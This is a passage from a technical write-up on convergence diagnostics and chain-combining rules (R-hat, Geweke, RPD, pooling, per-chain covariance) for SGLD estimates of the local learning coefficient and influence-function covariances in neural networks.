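ρₖ = 1 − ( W − average of s_c² · ρₖ,c ) / V

where ρₖ,c is the autocorrelation in chain c. If the chains agree, V is close to W and the formula reduces to an average of the autocorrelations. If they disagree, V is larger, every ρₖ moves towards 1 and the ESS collapses. For chains that never leave separate regions, it ends up close to the number of regions they have found.

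### A small R-hat with a large gap

Because R-hat measures the gap between chains against the scatter of their draws, noisy draws can hide a large gap. Suppose that two chains of 1,000 draws have mean LLCs of 20 and 24, and that the individual draws have a standard deviation of 40. The variance of the two means is 8, and W is 1,600, so

R-hat = √(0.999 + 8/1,600) ≈ 1.002

These chains easily pass an R-hat threshold of 1.01, although the second estimate is 20% higher than the first. They would still pass if the second mean were 28, and that mean would have to be 46 for R-hat to reach 1.1.

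The calculation is correct, but it compares the gap between the chain means with the scatter of the draws, while the researcher probably wants to know how large the gap is relative to the LLC. A gap of 4 is small compared with a scatter of 40, but not compared with an LLC of about 22. The standard error of the overall mean, estimated from these two chains, is 2, or 9% of the LLC estimate, and this standard error is itself very uncertain because there are only two chains.

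A scatter of 40 is much more than the landscape alone would produce. In the quadratic case, an LLC of 20 comes with a scatter of √20, or about 4.5. The rest could easily be measurement noise. If each loss comes from a fresh minibatch and has an error of 0.125, multiplying that error by an nβ of 320 gives a scatter of 40. If the researcher had measured the losses on a fixed evaluation set and found the same two means with a scatter of 4.5, R-hat would have been 1.18. Reusing the minibatch losses from the SGLD steps, as Carroll and colleagues do, saves computation but makes R-hat less sensitive. The effect is smaller with their minibatches of 1,024 examples than it would be with batches of 64.

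It therefore helps to print the chain means next to R-hat, in the units of the final result, and to decide beforehand how large a gap between them would change the conclusion. A gap of 4 between chains probably does not matter when comparing networks with LLCs of 20 and 60, but it does matter when the networks differ by only 3, whatever the value of R-hat.

### Which quantity to test

R-hat applies to one observable at a time, and the same chains can pass on one and fail on another. The weights are usually a poor choice of observable, even though they determine everything else.

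Izmailov and colleagues provide the best-known evidence. They sampled the posterior distributions of an image classifier and a text classifier with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is more accurate than SGLD but needs far more computation, on 512 specialised processors. They then computed R-hat for every weight and every predicted probability on the test data. On their scale, about 91% of the image predictions and 98% of the text predictions had values below 1.1. Most weights also had low values, but enough had very large values to show that the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023), a tutorial, likewise reports much higher R-hat values for the weights of neural networks than for those of linear models fitted to the same data.

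Symmetry can explain such a result. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Two chains that hold the units in opposite order therefore make the same predictions, even though every weight involved differs. Chains that all start at w* are unlikely to differ in this way, because a chain would have to cross a region of high loss to swap the units.

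The chains can still disagree about the weights because of flat directions. Until the tether has a noticeable effect, a weight that does not affect the loss follows a random walk. If the chains start at the same point and take T steps, each with variance ε, the variance of the chain means is about εT/3 and the variance within a chain is about εT/6. R-hat is then √(1 + 2), or about 1.73, regardless of T. The ResNet18 chains of Lau and colleagues were far too short for the weights to settle along flat directions, so values near 1.73 would have been normal there. This disagreement need not affect the LLC unless the weights later drift into regions where the loss does change.

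Averaging R-hat over all the weights is also misleading, because the deeper layers make the whole network look converged. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran up to twelve chains on small regression networks and found that the weights in the deeper hidden layers moved much more than those in the first. A large within-chain variance lowers R-hat, so the deeper layers bring down the average. They recommend looking at each layer separately.

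Sommer and colleagues also found that R-hat is not always good in function space. It was mostly close to 1.1 when computed on each draw's prediction error, but often considerably worse on the log-likelihood, which also depends on how confident the predictions are. They conclude that chains should not be penalised for disagreeing, because several chains in different regions predict better together than a single chain does. Their alternative, chain-wise R-hat, splits one chain into four pieces and compares only those. In models that predicted well, its values were close to 1.1 or lower.

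Their conclusion does not carry over to the LLC. The LLC describes the neighbourhood of one w*, so lasting disagreement between its chains is a sign of poor sampling. Chain-wise R-hat is still useful alongside the ordinary kind. If the ordinary value is high and the chain-wise values are low, the chains have settled in different places, and running them longer may not bring them together. If both are high, the chains are still moving.

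For the LLC, the quantity to test is the loss used in the estimate. R-hat does not change when the same constant is added to every value or when every value is multiplied by the same nonzero constant, so the raw loss and the LLC values give the same R-hat, provided all chains use the same evaluation data. If each chain has its own evaluation set, one should first subtract the loss at w* on that set to remove the offset.

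Chains can have the same total loss and still differ in ways that matter for influence functions and susceptibilities. One chain may average 2.0 on computer code and 4.0 on prose, and another 2.4 and 3.6. On an evaluation set with equal amounts of both, each chain's total is 3.0. Studies that use individual losses should therefore compute R-hat for each example, or at least for each group of similar examples. They should look at the whole distribution of values rather than only the maximum, because some values will be high by chance. With four settled chains of 100 effective draws each, R-hat is typically about 1.005, but about 1% of examples will exceed 1.019.

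Even good values for the individual losses do not show that the covariances agree. As Vats and Knudson point out, R-hat corresponds to the ESS of whatever one computes it on, so for the average of some function of the draws one must apply it to that function. A covariance is the average of a product. For a training example i and an observable φ, the quantity to test at draw t of chain c is

q_ct = ( ℓᵢ(w_ct) − chain c's mean of ℓᵢ ) · ( φ(w_ct) − chain c's mean of φ )

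The average of q over a chain is that chain's own covariance, apart from a factor very close to 1. It is important to subtract the chain's own means when computing q. With two chains of equal length, the overall mean is exactly halfway between the chain means, so subtracting it instead would add the same amount to both chains' averages, however far apart the chains are, and R-hat on q would not detect the gap. Tests of ℓᵢ and φ themselves do detect it, so they are still needed alongside the test of q.

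Products are much noisier than losses, which makes masking worse. Suppose that ℓᵢ and φ both have a standard deviation of 1, and that their covariance is 0.1 in one chain of 1,000 draws and −0.1 in another. For normal draws, q has a variance of about 1.01 and R-hat is 1.009, so the chains pass the strict threshold even though their covariances have opposite signs. Even if all the chains agreed on 0.1, 400 effective draws of the product would leave a standard error of 0.05, half the estimate. A matrix for a thousand examples has about half a million distinct entries, so in practice one would test the entries or combinations that the conclusions depend on, and report each chain's estimates separately.

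### Drift within a chain

Some diagnostics check for drift by comparing the beginning of a chain with its end. The Geweke diagnostic discards the burn-in, subtracts the mean of the last 50% of the remaining draws from the mean of the first 10%, and divides the difference by its standard error. If the chain has settled, the score should usually lie between −2 and 2.

Carroll and colleagues applied it to LLC estimates for transformers with about 2.65 million parameters, which they had trained to perform linear regression on examples in the input. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps per checkpoint and discarded the first 2,500 steps. The Geweke scores suggested that most chains were far from converged, although most of the loss traces looked flat. They therefore introduced the relative percentage difference (RPD), which uses the same two means but divides by the overall mean:

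RPD = 100% · ( mean of last 50% − mean of first 10% ) / overall mean

The RPD was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were the checkpoints whose traces also looked unsettled. Carroll and colleagues disregarded the extreme Geweke scores, which they attributed to tiny trends in tightly clustered draws.

The two measures can easily diverge in this way. Suppose that 1,500 independent draws have a standard deviation of 2 around an LLC of 100, and that the two means differ by 0.9. The standard error of the difference is 0.18, so the Geweke score is 5, while the RPD is 0.9%. If the draws are instead autocorrelated, with an autocorrelation time of 25, the correct standard error is five times as large and the score falls to 1. A program that treats autocorrelated draws as independent will therefore raise many false alarms.

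In this case the Geweke scores were probably right that the chains had not fully settled. With a step size of 0.00005 and γ of 0.01, a flat direction has an autocorrelation time of millions of steps, and the chains ran for only 4,000. The RPD is a more practical measure because it shows how much the estimate changed over the kept draws. For a steady drift, it captures 70% of the total change over those draws, so an RPD of 1% means the trace rose by about 1.4%. How much further the trace would have risen in a longer run is unknown.

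Ignoring a drift of 1% or 2% is reasonable when the networks being compared differ by much more than that. But the unsettled traces came from the final checkpoints of models trained on few distinct tasks, and a central argument of the paper compares the LLCs of such models with those of models trained on many. If the losses were still rising, the LLC estimates for the models trained on few tasks are somewhat too low.

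Unlike R-hat, the RPD changes when a constant is added to every loss value. Suppose the loss at w* is 3, the average loss over the draws is 3.5, and the two chains' mean losses differ by 0.03. The RPD is 0.9% for the raw loss but 6% for the LLC, which depends only on the excess of 0.5 over the loss at w*. One should therefore subtract the loss at w* before calculating the RPD.

### Many observables or many short chains

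Testing a thousand observables separately can miss a disagreement in some combination of them. Multivariate R-hat, which Stephen Brooks and Gelman proposed in 1998, looks for the combination on which the chains disagree most. It replaces W and B with covariance matrices **W** and **B**, and the ratio B/W with the largest eigenvalue of **W**⁻¹**B**:

multivariate R-hat = √( (T − 1)/T + λ_max(**W**⁻¹**B**)/T )

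With hundreds of observables and only a few chains, the chains will nearly always seem to disagree on some linear combination of the observables by chance. For four fully converged chains of 200 independent draws each and 500 observables, the formula gives about 1.8 or more. If there are more observables than total draws across the chains, **W** has no inverse and the statistic is undefined.

Vats and Knudson argue that the largest eigenvalue is needlessly strict. They replace it with a geometric mean over all directions, using their batch estimate in place of **B**. In an example with ten parameters, the result stayed close to the ordinary R-hat values, while Brooks and Gelman's version was much higher. But the geometric mean can be too lenient, because one bad direction among many good ones hardly affects it. If one of ten directions has a variance ratio 100 times as large as the rest,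 the geometric mean rises only by a factor of 1.6. For neural networks, it is probably better to choose a few combinations in advance, such as the average loss on each type of text, and compute the ordinary R-hat for each.

Running hundreds of short chains in parallel creates a different problem, because R-hat can stay high even when the chains no longer depend on their starting points. Margossian and colleagues divide the variance of a chain's mean into two parts. The nonstationary variance comes from the starting point and disappears once the chain no longer depends on it. The persistent variance comes from the limited number of draws, and a longer burn-in does not remove it. If each chain has five effective draws, R-hat is about 1.10 even after a perfect burn-in, and adding more such chains does not lower it.

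Their solution, nested R-hat, groups the chains into superchains. All the chains in a superchain start at the same point but use different random numbers, and each superchain has its own starting point. The statistic is

nested R-hat = √(1 + B_s/W_s)

where B_s is the variance of the superchain means. W_s is the average variance inside a superchain, counting both the spread within its chains and the spread between them. Averaging over M chains divides the persistent variance by M and leaves the nonstationary part as it was. With 16 chains of five effective draws in each superchain, the value after a perfect burn-in falls from 1.10 to 1.006, so a higher value now points to the starting points. *Combining longitudinal cohort studies to examine cardiovascular risk factor trajectories* (2025) used eight superchains of 16 chains and kept only 40 draws from each chain. To obtain eight different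 starting points, the researchers first fitted their model to eight random tenths of the data.

Chains that all start at w* form a single superchain, so B_s is undefined for them. The nonstationary variance is the variation between starting points, so with only one starting point it is zero even when the burn-in is much too short. The ordinary R-hat of such chains therefore reflects the scatter of the draws and gives little indication of whether the burn-in was long enough. To use nested R-hat, one could start four or more chains from each of several slightly displaced points, like those of the test chains described earlier.

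## Combining chains to estimate the local learning coefficient

The LLC is the easiest result to combine across chains because the estimate depends on the draws only through their average loss. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *interpreting complexity* describes averaging over chains as the usual way to calculate it. If the chains are well behaved and equally long, only the error bar is left to calculate. Combining them is harder when a chain stops early, settles far from the others, gives a negative estimate or fails altogether.

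### Pooling and averaging

Suppose chain c has T_c draws with a mean loss of m_c. One can pool the draws of all C chains, or take the simple average of the chain means:

pooled mean = Σ T_c · m_c / Σ T_c

average of chain means = (1/C) · Σ m_c

If every chain has the same number of draws, T_c cancels and the two results are identical. Averaging the chains' LLCs gives the same number as converting the average loss into an LLC, as long as all chains share the same nβ and baseline L(w*).

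When the chains differ in length, pooling weights each one by its length. For example, if three chains of 1,000 draws each have an LLC of 40 and a fourth of 100 draws has an LLC of 60, the pooled estimate is 40.6 and the simple average is 45. If all four sample the same distribution, pooling is more precise, because the variance of a chain's mean is inversely proportional to its length. Here the simple average would have 2.5 times the variance of the pooled mean.

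Why a chain stopped early matters more than how the chains are weighted. A chain that hit a time limit is just a short chain. If a chain stopped because the network's weights diverged, its last draws may already have been diverging, and neither rule corrects for that. A chain that stopped during burn-in has no draws, so its mean is zero divided by zero, which most programs record as NaN ("not a number").

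Weighting each chain by its own apparent precision is riskier than either rule, because a chain that is stuck in one place has little scatter and so looks precise. If three chains give LLC estimates near 42 with standard errors of 2, and a stuck chain gives 90 with a standard error of 0.5, weighting by inverse variance gives a combined estimate of about 82.

### The standard error across chains

Let λ_c be the estimate from chain c and λ̄ the average over chains. If the chains are independent and each estimate has variance v, their sum has variance Cv, and their average has variance Cv/C², or v/C. The spread of the chain estimates supplies v:

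s² = Σ (λ_c − λ̄)² / (C − 1)

standard error = s / √C

The formula does not need the autocorrelation time, because s already reflects it. It also works for chains of unequal length. If the chains share the same true mean, s²/C is still an unbiased estimate of the variance of their simple average, which is a good reason to accept that average's lower precision.

Four chains of 200 draws each give LLC estimates of 41, 43, 42 and 46, with a mean of 43. Their standard deviation s is 2.2, and the standard error of the mean is 1.1. The standard deviation measures how far a single chain's estimate typically falls from the mean, and it stays about the same as more chains are added. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean itself, and it halves when the number of chains quadruples.

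A third number, the naive standard error, is calculated as if all 800 draws were independent. In the quadratic case the draws have a standard deviation of √43, or 6.6, so the naive error is 6.6/√800, or 0.23. This is less than a quarter of the error estimated from the variation between chains. The discrepancy corresponds to an autocorrelation time of about 22 draws.

The multiplier for a 95% interval comes from Student's t distribution. With four chains it is 3.18, which gives 43 ± 3.4. With the usual 1.96, the interval would contain the true mean only about 86% of the time.

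| Chains | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Half-width of the interval, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates LLCs for agents that learn to find a piece of cheese in a grid. The chain means varied more than is usual for networks trained on labelled data, so the researchers ran five chains rather than the four they call standard. The fifth chain narrows the interval by 22%, and more than half of the narrowing comes from the smaller t multiplier.

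A published "±" may include real differences between networks as well as sampling error. The same study gives the LLC of its agents in the first phase of training as 28.4 ± 5.7, where 5.7 is the standard deviation across 25 separately trained agents. Lau and colleagues show 95% intervals for their ResNet18 over five runs, each with new initial weights, training and sampling. They used the default method in the plotting library Seaborn, which resamples the five results at random. With only five results, its intervals are a little under two-thirds as wide as those from the t distribution. Neither spread isolates the sampling error for a single network, which requires several chains from the same w*. Lau and colleagues did repeat each chain four times for this purpose when they studied a digit classifier.

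### One chain far above the others

Suppose four chains give LLC estimates of 41, 43, 42 and 90. Their mean is 54, with a standard error of 12 and a 95% interval from 16 to 92. The median is 42.5. The chain closest to the mean is 11 below it.

The standard error of 12 is also the distance by which the fourth chain moved the mean. If all chains but one agree exactly, and the odd one is a distance D away, the mean moves by D/C. In that case s is D/√C, so the standard error is also D/C, and the interval always includes the value on which the other chains agree. But "54 ± 12" doesn't show that three chains lie within 2 of one another and the fourth is 47 above the nearest of them, so the four estimates belong next to it.

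Taking the mean assumes that the outlying chain is a fair sample. This is reasonable if all the chains are short and noisy. It is also correct if the local posterior includes a higher-loss region and the chains reach it in proportion to its probability. Chains of a few thousand steps that all start at w* are unlikely to reach it in that proportion, because the number that get there depends largely on how hard it is to leave the starting region.

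Using the median assumes that most chains are right and that any outlier has malfunctioned, so its distance from the others carries no information. The median would still be 42.5 if the fourth chain had returned 900. It does not help when half the chains disagree with the other half. Two chains at 42 and two at 90 have a median of 66, the same as their mean. When no chain has malfunctioned, the median is slightly less precise than the mean. For normally distributed estimates, its standard error is about 9% larger with four chains and about 25% larger with many.

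One should take the median over chains, not over draws, because the losses of individual draws have a skewed distribution. In the quadratic case, the median draw gives roughly the true LLC minus 1/3. This error is negligible if the true LLC is 42, but if it is 1/2, the median draw gives 0.23.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the estimates at each end, assuming bad chains make up no more than that share. With four chains, dropping the highest and lowest estimates and averaging the other two gives the median. With twenty chains, trimming 10% at each end removes the top two and bottom two. If seventeen chains are at 42 and three are at 90, one bad chain remains after trimming and the trimmed mean is 45, compared with a mean of 49.2 and a median of 42.

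Evidence about the cause is more useful than any of these rules. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a step size makes the sampler unstable, which first inflates the LLC estimate and can eventually produce NaN values. To check for this, they calculate the acceptance probability used by a related algorithm, which rejects some steps to correct errors caused by the step size, but they don't reject any steps themselves. They suggest calculating it on about one step in twenty and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

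Their written advice for values outside this range is backwards. It recommends a larger step size when the acceptance probability is too low, but a low value means that the steps are already too large. If the chain at 90 has a much lower acceptance probability than the other three, it has probably malfunctioned and the median is a sensible choice. If all four chains have similar acceptance probabilities, the chain at 90 may have found a real feature of the landscape.

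### Negative estimates

If four chains give LLC estimates of 30, 31, 29 and −50, their mean is 10. That is a plausible LLC for a small network, so a reader who sees only the mean has no reason to doubt it. The standard error of 20 suggests a problem, but only the separate estimates show that three chains agree closely and the fourth is far below them.

The true LLC cannot be negative, because the volume of low-loss settings cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks. A negative estimate means the average loss over the chain's draws was lower than the loss at w*. If nβ is 30, an estimate of −50 means the average was 1.67 lower, so the sampler has in effect trained the network further. If nβ is 2,000, the same estimate means a difference of only 0.025, which measurement error could explain.

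Lau and colleagues give two causes for a negative estimate. Either w* is not near a local minimum, or it is, but the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. The LLC is defined at w* only if some neighbourhood of w* contains no setting with a lower loss. If such a neighbourhood exists and the fourth chain has left it, the other three may still be right, and their agreement near 30 is some evidence that they are. If it does not exist, the LLC at w* is undefined, and the three chains may agree only because they have not yet reached a region of lower loss. A few hundred steps of ordinary training from w*, with a small learning rate, can help to distinguish these cases. If the loss on the full dataset falls steadily, w* is not a minimum.

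Replacing negative estimates with zero is a bad idea. Here it would raise the mean from 10 to 22.5, which looks even more plausible, and hide the evidence of a problem. Dropping only the negative estimates also biases the mean upward when the LLC is small. If the true value is 5 and single-chain estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, about 16% are negative and the rest average 6.4. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverged cases by hand from their ResNet18 results, but report that these were too rare to change the curves.

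To prevent negative estimates, Lau and colleagues mention using a smaller step size or a shorter chain, which may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, or a stronger tether, which can overwhelm the signal from the loss. Overall, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists a small step size, along with a weak tether and a high nβ, among the conditions under which the sampler trains the network.

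Both observations can be true. For a fixed number of steps, a smaller step size keeps the chain closer to w*. In a longer chain, it also removes some of the numerical error that had been keeping the loss up, so the chain can follow a downward slope more closely. Lowering the step size and lengthening the chain may therefore turn a misleading positive estimate into a negative one that is at least informative.

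### How NaN values spread or vanish

When a chain's weights grow beyond the largest number the computer can represent, they become infinite and then NaN. Each SGLD update adds a step to the previous weights, and NaN plus anything is NaN, so the chain never recovers. An ordinary mean over the chains is then NaN too, which is inconvenient but makes the failure obvious.

Many data tools instead skip NaN values without a warning. Version 2 of devinterp returns its results as objects from xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays, and xarray's mean skips NaN by default when the data are ordinary decimal numbers. Chains at 41, 43, 42 and NaN then have a mean of 42, which doesn't show that one of them failed. If the code then divides s by √4 and multiplies by 3.18, instead of dividing by √3 and multiplying by 4.30, the interval is 36% too narrow. By default, xarray and NumPy also use C rather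 than C − 1 as the divisor in the standard deviation, which makes s 13% too small for four chains.

Skipping NaN values within a chain can distort the estimate more, because the draws just before the explosion are often enormous. Suppose a chain has 119 draws near 42, then one at 10,000, and then 80 that are NaN. If the program skips the NaN values, the chain's estimate is about 125.

Filters can also behave unexpectedly, because any comparison with NaN is false. A rule that keeps estimates above zero removes a NaN chain, while a rule that removes estimates below zero leaves it in. The safest approach is to count the finite draws in every chain before averaging, and to record how many chains failed.

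### What devinterp averages

PyPI's example for version 2 runs four chains but prints no error bar. One line of code can compute the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of `llc_per_chain`, with C − 1 in the denominator, by √4. The minimal example for version 1.2.0 on PyPI retrieves only the mean, although the list of known issues on the same page describes LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science".

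Version 1 also has a plot for choosing sampler settings, which Timaeus documents as `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer`. By default it runs the estimator for eight step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.01, each with eight inverse temperatures, and reduces every combination to one final LLC value. That value is by default an average over the last 50 draws in the trace, so if the draws are five steps apart, the average spans 250 sampler steps.

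With chains of 200 draws, the plot therefore uses only the last 50. If the trace rises steadily from 30 to 50, the plotted value is 47.5, while the mean of all 200 draws is 40. Discarding the earlier draws acts as extra burn-in, which is sensible when scanning too many settings to inspect each trace. It also roughly doubles the standard error of the estimate from a settled chain. If the autocorrelation time is 50 draws, each chain contributes about one effective draw to the plot.

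A single value per combination also hides disagreement between chains. Chains at 41, 43, 42 and 90 give the same point as four chains at 54. According to the comment in *interpreting complexity*, bad sampler settings make estimates differ significantly between chains, so a plot for choosing settings should also show the spread. One can compute the spread from the same trace by averaging each row separately.

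### An error in the shared baseline

In practice, the researcher measures the loss at w* once and subtracts that measurement from every chain's average loss. If the measurement is too high by e, every chain's LLC is too low by nβ · e. An error of 0.05 shifts all the estimates by 1.5 when nβ is 30 and by 100 when nβ is 2,000. The spread between chains does not change, so the standard error and R-hat stay the same, and using the median instead of the mean does not remove the error.

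A baseline error matters much more at high nβ because the gap between the draws' average loss and the baseline shrinks. For a true LLC of 40, that gap is 1.33 when nβ is 30, so an error of 0.05 changes the estimate by about 4%. When nβ is 2,000, the gap is only 0.02, and the same error makes every chain return about −60 if the baseline is too high, or about 140 if it is too low. More chains would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. When all the chains are negative by a similar amount, a baseline error is therefore as plausible a cause as a problem with w*.

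If the loss varies across examples with a standard deviation of 1, a baseline measured on 400 random examples typically has an error of 0.05. At an nβ of 2,000, reducing the resulting error in the LLC to 1 would take four million examples if they are independent of the ones used for the draws. Measuring the baseline and the draws on the same data takes far fewer examples, because most of the error cancels.

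Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the full dataset but reuse the sampler's minibatch losses for the draws. This mismatch hardly matters in their longest ResNet18 chains. The 300 draws they kept used 2,048 images each, or about twelve passes through the 50,000 training images, so both averages cover practically the same data. A short chain on a very large text dataset covers only a small part of it. If each chain has its own minibatches, the resulting error differs between chains and contributes to their spread, unlike an error in the baseline.

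Another option is to measure the loss at w* on the same minibatch as each draw and average the differences. This takes one more loss evaluation per draw. If the losses at w and w* each have a standard deviation of 1 across examples and their correlation is 0.99, then with minibatches of 64 the error of a single draw falls from 0.125 to 0.018.

More data cannot fix the error that arises when the program computes the baseline loss differently from the losses of the draws. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually adds a constant to every estimate if it is active for the draws but not for the baseline. Rounding can also add a constant. For losses between 2 and 4, bfloat16 rounds by up to 0.0078, which becomes an error of about 16 in the LLC when nβ is 2,000. Rounding errors in the draws largely average out, but if the baseline is stored in this format, its single rounding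 error affects every chain. A direct test is to run the unchanged weights w* through the code that measures the draws. The resulting LLC should be zero, apart from minibatch noise.

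## Combining chains to estimate covariances

A covariance measures how two observables move together around their means, so a researcher with several chains has to decide which means to subtract. One can subtract each chain's own mean or the mean of all the draws, or average the chains before subtracting anything. Subtracting either kind of mean gives nearly the same covariance if the chains are long and agree, but the results can have opposite signs if the chains disagree.

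### Four rules

Suppose there are C chains of T draws each. Let a_ct and b_ct be the values of two observables, such as the losses on two examples, at draw t of chain c. Let ā_c and b̄_c be their means within chain c, and let ā and b̄ be their means over all draws across all chains.

Cross-chain covariance pairs one observable in chain c with the other observable in a different chain d, draw by draw:

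cross-chain covariance = (1/T) · Σ_t (a_ct − ā_c)(b_dt − b̄_d)

With more than two chains, one averages this over all C(C − 1) ordered pairs.

Trace averaging merges the chains before computing anything. At each draw number t, it replaces the C values of each observable with their averages A_t and B_t, and then takes the covariance of the two merged traces:

trace averaging = (1/T) · Σ_t (A_t − ā)(B_t − b̄)

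Per-chain averaging computes a covariance K_c inside each chain and averages the results:

K_c = (1/T) · Σ_t (a_ct − ā_c)(b_ct − b̄_c)

per-chain averaging = (1/C) · Σ_c K_c

Pooling treats all the draws as one sample with one mean per observable:

pooling = (1/CT) · Σ_c Σ_t (a_ct − ā)(b_ct − b̄)

These formulas divide by the number of draws n instead of n − 1 so that the relations between them are exact. For a chain of 100 draws, the two choices differ by 1%. A BIF or a susceptibility is the negative of the estimated covariance.

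### One dataset, four answers

Suppose two chains have four draws each, with the values of the two observables in brackets:

Chain 1: (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1)

Chain 2: (5, 6), (5, 6), (6, 5), (6, 5)

Within each chain, one observable goes up whenever the other goes down. But both observables have a mean of 1.5 in chain 1 and 5.5 in chain 2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-chain covariance | (−0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25)/4 | 0 |
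| Trace averaging | covariance of (3, 4), (3.5, 3.5), (3.5, 3.5), (4, 3) | −0.125 |
| Per-chain averaging | −0.25 in each chain | −0.25 |
| Pooling | all eight draws around a mean of 3.5 | +3.75 |

R-hat is about 4.97 for each observable, so the chains plainly disagree. The covariances alone give no hint of this.

To see where the 3.75 comes from, split each deviation from the overall mean into two parts:

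a_ct − ā = (a_ct − ā_c) + (ā_c − ā)

Do the same for b and multiply the two sums. This gives four products. Two of them multiply a deviation inside the chain by a number that is constant along the chain, and they disappear in the sum because the deviations inside a chain add up to zero. The other two give

pooled covariance = average of K_c + (1/C) · Σ_c (ā_c − ā)(b̄_c − b̄)

Pooling is therefore per-chain averaging plus the covariance of the chain means. In the example, the chain means lie 2 below and 2 above the overall mean for both observables, so their covariance is 4, and −0.25 + 4 = 3.75. (If the chains differ in length, each chain counts in proportion to its number of draws.)

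Trace averaging has a similar breakdown. Multiplying A_t by B_t produces C² products, of which C pair a chain with itself and the rest pair two different chains, so

trace averaging = (1/C) · (average of K_c) + ((C − 1)/C) · (average cross-chain covariance)

With two chains, this is half of −0.25 plus half of 0.

Cross-chain covariance and trace averaging also depend on which draws have the same position in their chains. If chain 2 had produced the same four draws in the order (5, 6), (6, 5), (5, 6), (6, 5), both rules would give −0.25, while per-chain averaging and pooling would give the same results as before. Draw 3 of one independent chain has no connection with draw 3 of another, so an estimate of a property of the network should not depend on this pairing.

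### Using cross-chain covariance as a test

If two chains are independent and have settled, the expected covariance between them is zero, however strongly the observables are related inside each chain. The cross-chain covariance therefore contains no information about influence or susceptibility. Forgetting to subtract the means can make the observables appear strongly associated across chains. The average product of the first observable in chain 1 and the second in chain 2 is 8.25, but this is just the product of their means, 1.5 and 5.5.

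Because the expected value is zero, a clearly nonzero result means that the chains share something, such as drift. If one observable rises steadily by D_a over the kept draws and the other by D_b, their covariance is D_a · D_b/12, even when they come from different chains. Chains that climb together from w* are prone to this shared drift.

Chains may also share gradient noise if they use the same minibatches, which cross-chain covariance can detect but R-hat cannot. If shared noise supplies a fifth of the random motion, the covariance between a loss in one chain and the same loss in another is about a fifth of that loss's variance. Shifting one trace by several autocorrelation times and recomputing the covariance distinguishes shared noise from slow drift, because the effect of shared noise disappears while that of drift mostly remains.

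A single pair of chains gives a noisy test. For two unrelated observables, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 independent draws per chain, the standard error is 0.14. Averaging over the twelve ordered pairs from four chains reduces it to about 0.04.

Trace averaging is a poor rule because it weakens the signal but leaves the drift unchanged. Suppose twelve chains have a true covariance of 0.12, and a drift common to all of them adds 0.01. Per-chain averaging gives 0.13, while trace averaging gives 0.12/12 + 0.01, or 0.02. Multiplying by twelve to restore the signal also multiplies the drift, giving 0.24, twice the true value. Even without drift, the rescaled result has about 3.5 times the random error of per-chain averaging when the covariance is weak. With T draws per chain, this is because trace averaging computes the covariance from T averaged draws rather than all 12T draws.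 A better way to remove the drift is to subtract the average cross-chain covariance, 0.01, from the per-chain average.

The mistake is easy to make because researchers routinely average loss traces over chains to plot them or to estimate the LLC. Averaging is harmless for the LLC, but the averaged traces are not suitable for estimating covariances.

### Why covariances inside a chain are too small

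This leaves two of the four rules, per-chain averaging and pooling. They give different estimates even when every chain samples the right distribution, because a chain's mean is always slightly closer to that chain's draws than the true mean is.

Let μ_a and μ_b be the true means and K the true covariance. The covariance inside chain c is

K_c = (average of (a_ct − μ_a)(b_ct − μ_b) over the chain) − (ā_c − μ_a)(b̄_c − μ_b)

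For a settled chain, the expected value of the average is K. The last term is the product of the errors in the two chain means, and its expected value is the covariance of those means. For independent draws, that covariance is K/T. For correlated draws with autocorrelation time τ, it is about Kτ/T, so

expected K_c ≈ K · (1 − τ/T)

With an autocorrelation time of 20 and chains of 100 draws, the estimated covariance is about 20% too small. Averaging the estimates from four such chains reduces the random error but not this bias, which is the same in every chain. Pooling the chains subtracts the mean of all 400 draws, which is more accurate than the mean of one chain, so the estimate is only 20/400, or 5%, too small.

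*Globally-centered autocovariances in MCMC* (Agarwal and Vats, 2020) proves a more general version of this result that also covers covariances between draws k steps apart. The formula is an approximation for chains much longer than their autocorrelation time. If the correlations decay exponentially, the exact loss in this example is 18%.

The pooled covariance divides the sum over chain means by C. Dividing by C − 1 instead removes the remaining 5%, making the expected total exactly K if the chains are independent and settled. For a single observable, this total is the variance V in the numerator of R-hat.

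The correction matters because different pairs of observables have different autocorrelation times, so per-chain averaging shrinks some covariances more than others. Suppose the losses on two examples both depend on a slow direction in weight space, which contributes +0.10 to their covariance, and on a fast direction, which contributes −0.05. The true covariance is +0.05. If the chains are so short that each captures only a fifth of the slow contribution, per-chain averaging gives 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which has the wrong sign even though no chain is stuck. Pooling four chains recovers three-quarters of the missing 0.08, which gives +0.03.

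Slow directions matter for influence functions. Kreer and colleagues show that when the local posterior is approximately Gaussian, the main part of the BIF is a sum over directions. Each direction contributes minus the product of the two observables' slopes, divided by the curvature plus γ. Flat directions therefore get the most weight, and SGLD also moves most slowly along them. A direction that is flat for the average loss can still matter if moving along it raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another.

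The extreme case is a flat direction in which the tether has had no noticeable effect yet. There, the variance of the chain means is twice the variance within a chain, so pooling four chains gives 1 + (3/4) · 2 = 2.5 times the variance that per-chain averaging gives from the same draws. Kreer and colleagues' settings for Pythia models of several sizes come close to this case. With plain SGLD, per-chain averaging would have estimated the variance along a flat direction at about 11% of its final value, and pooling at about 25%. Both estimates are too low, so one needs longer chains or a faster sampler, which matters more here than the choice of rule.

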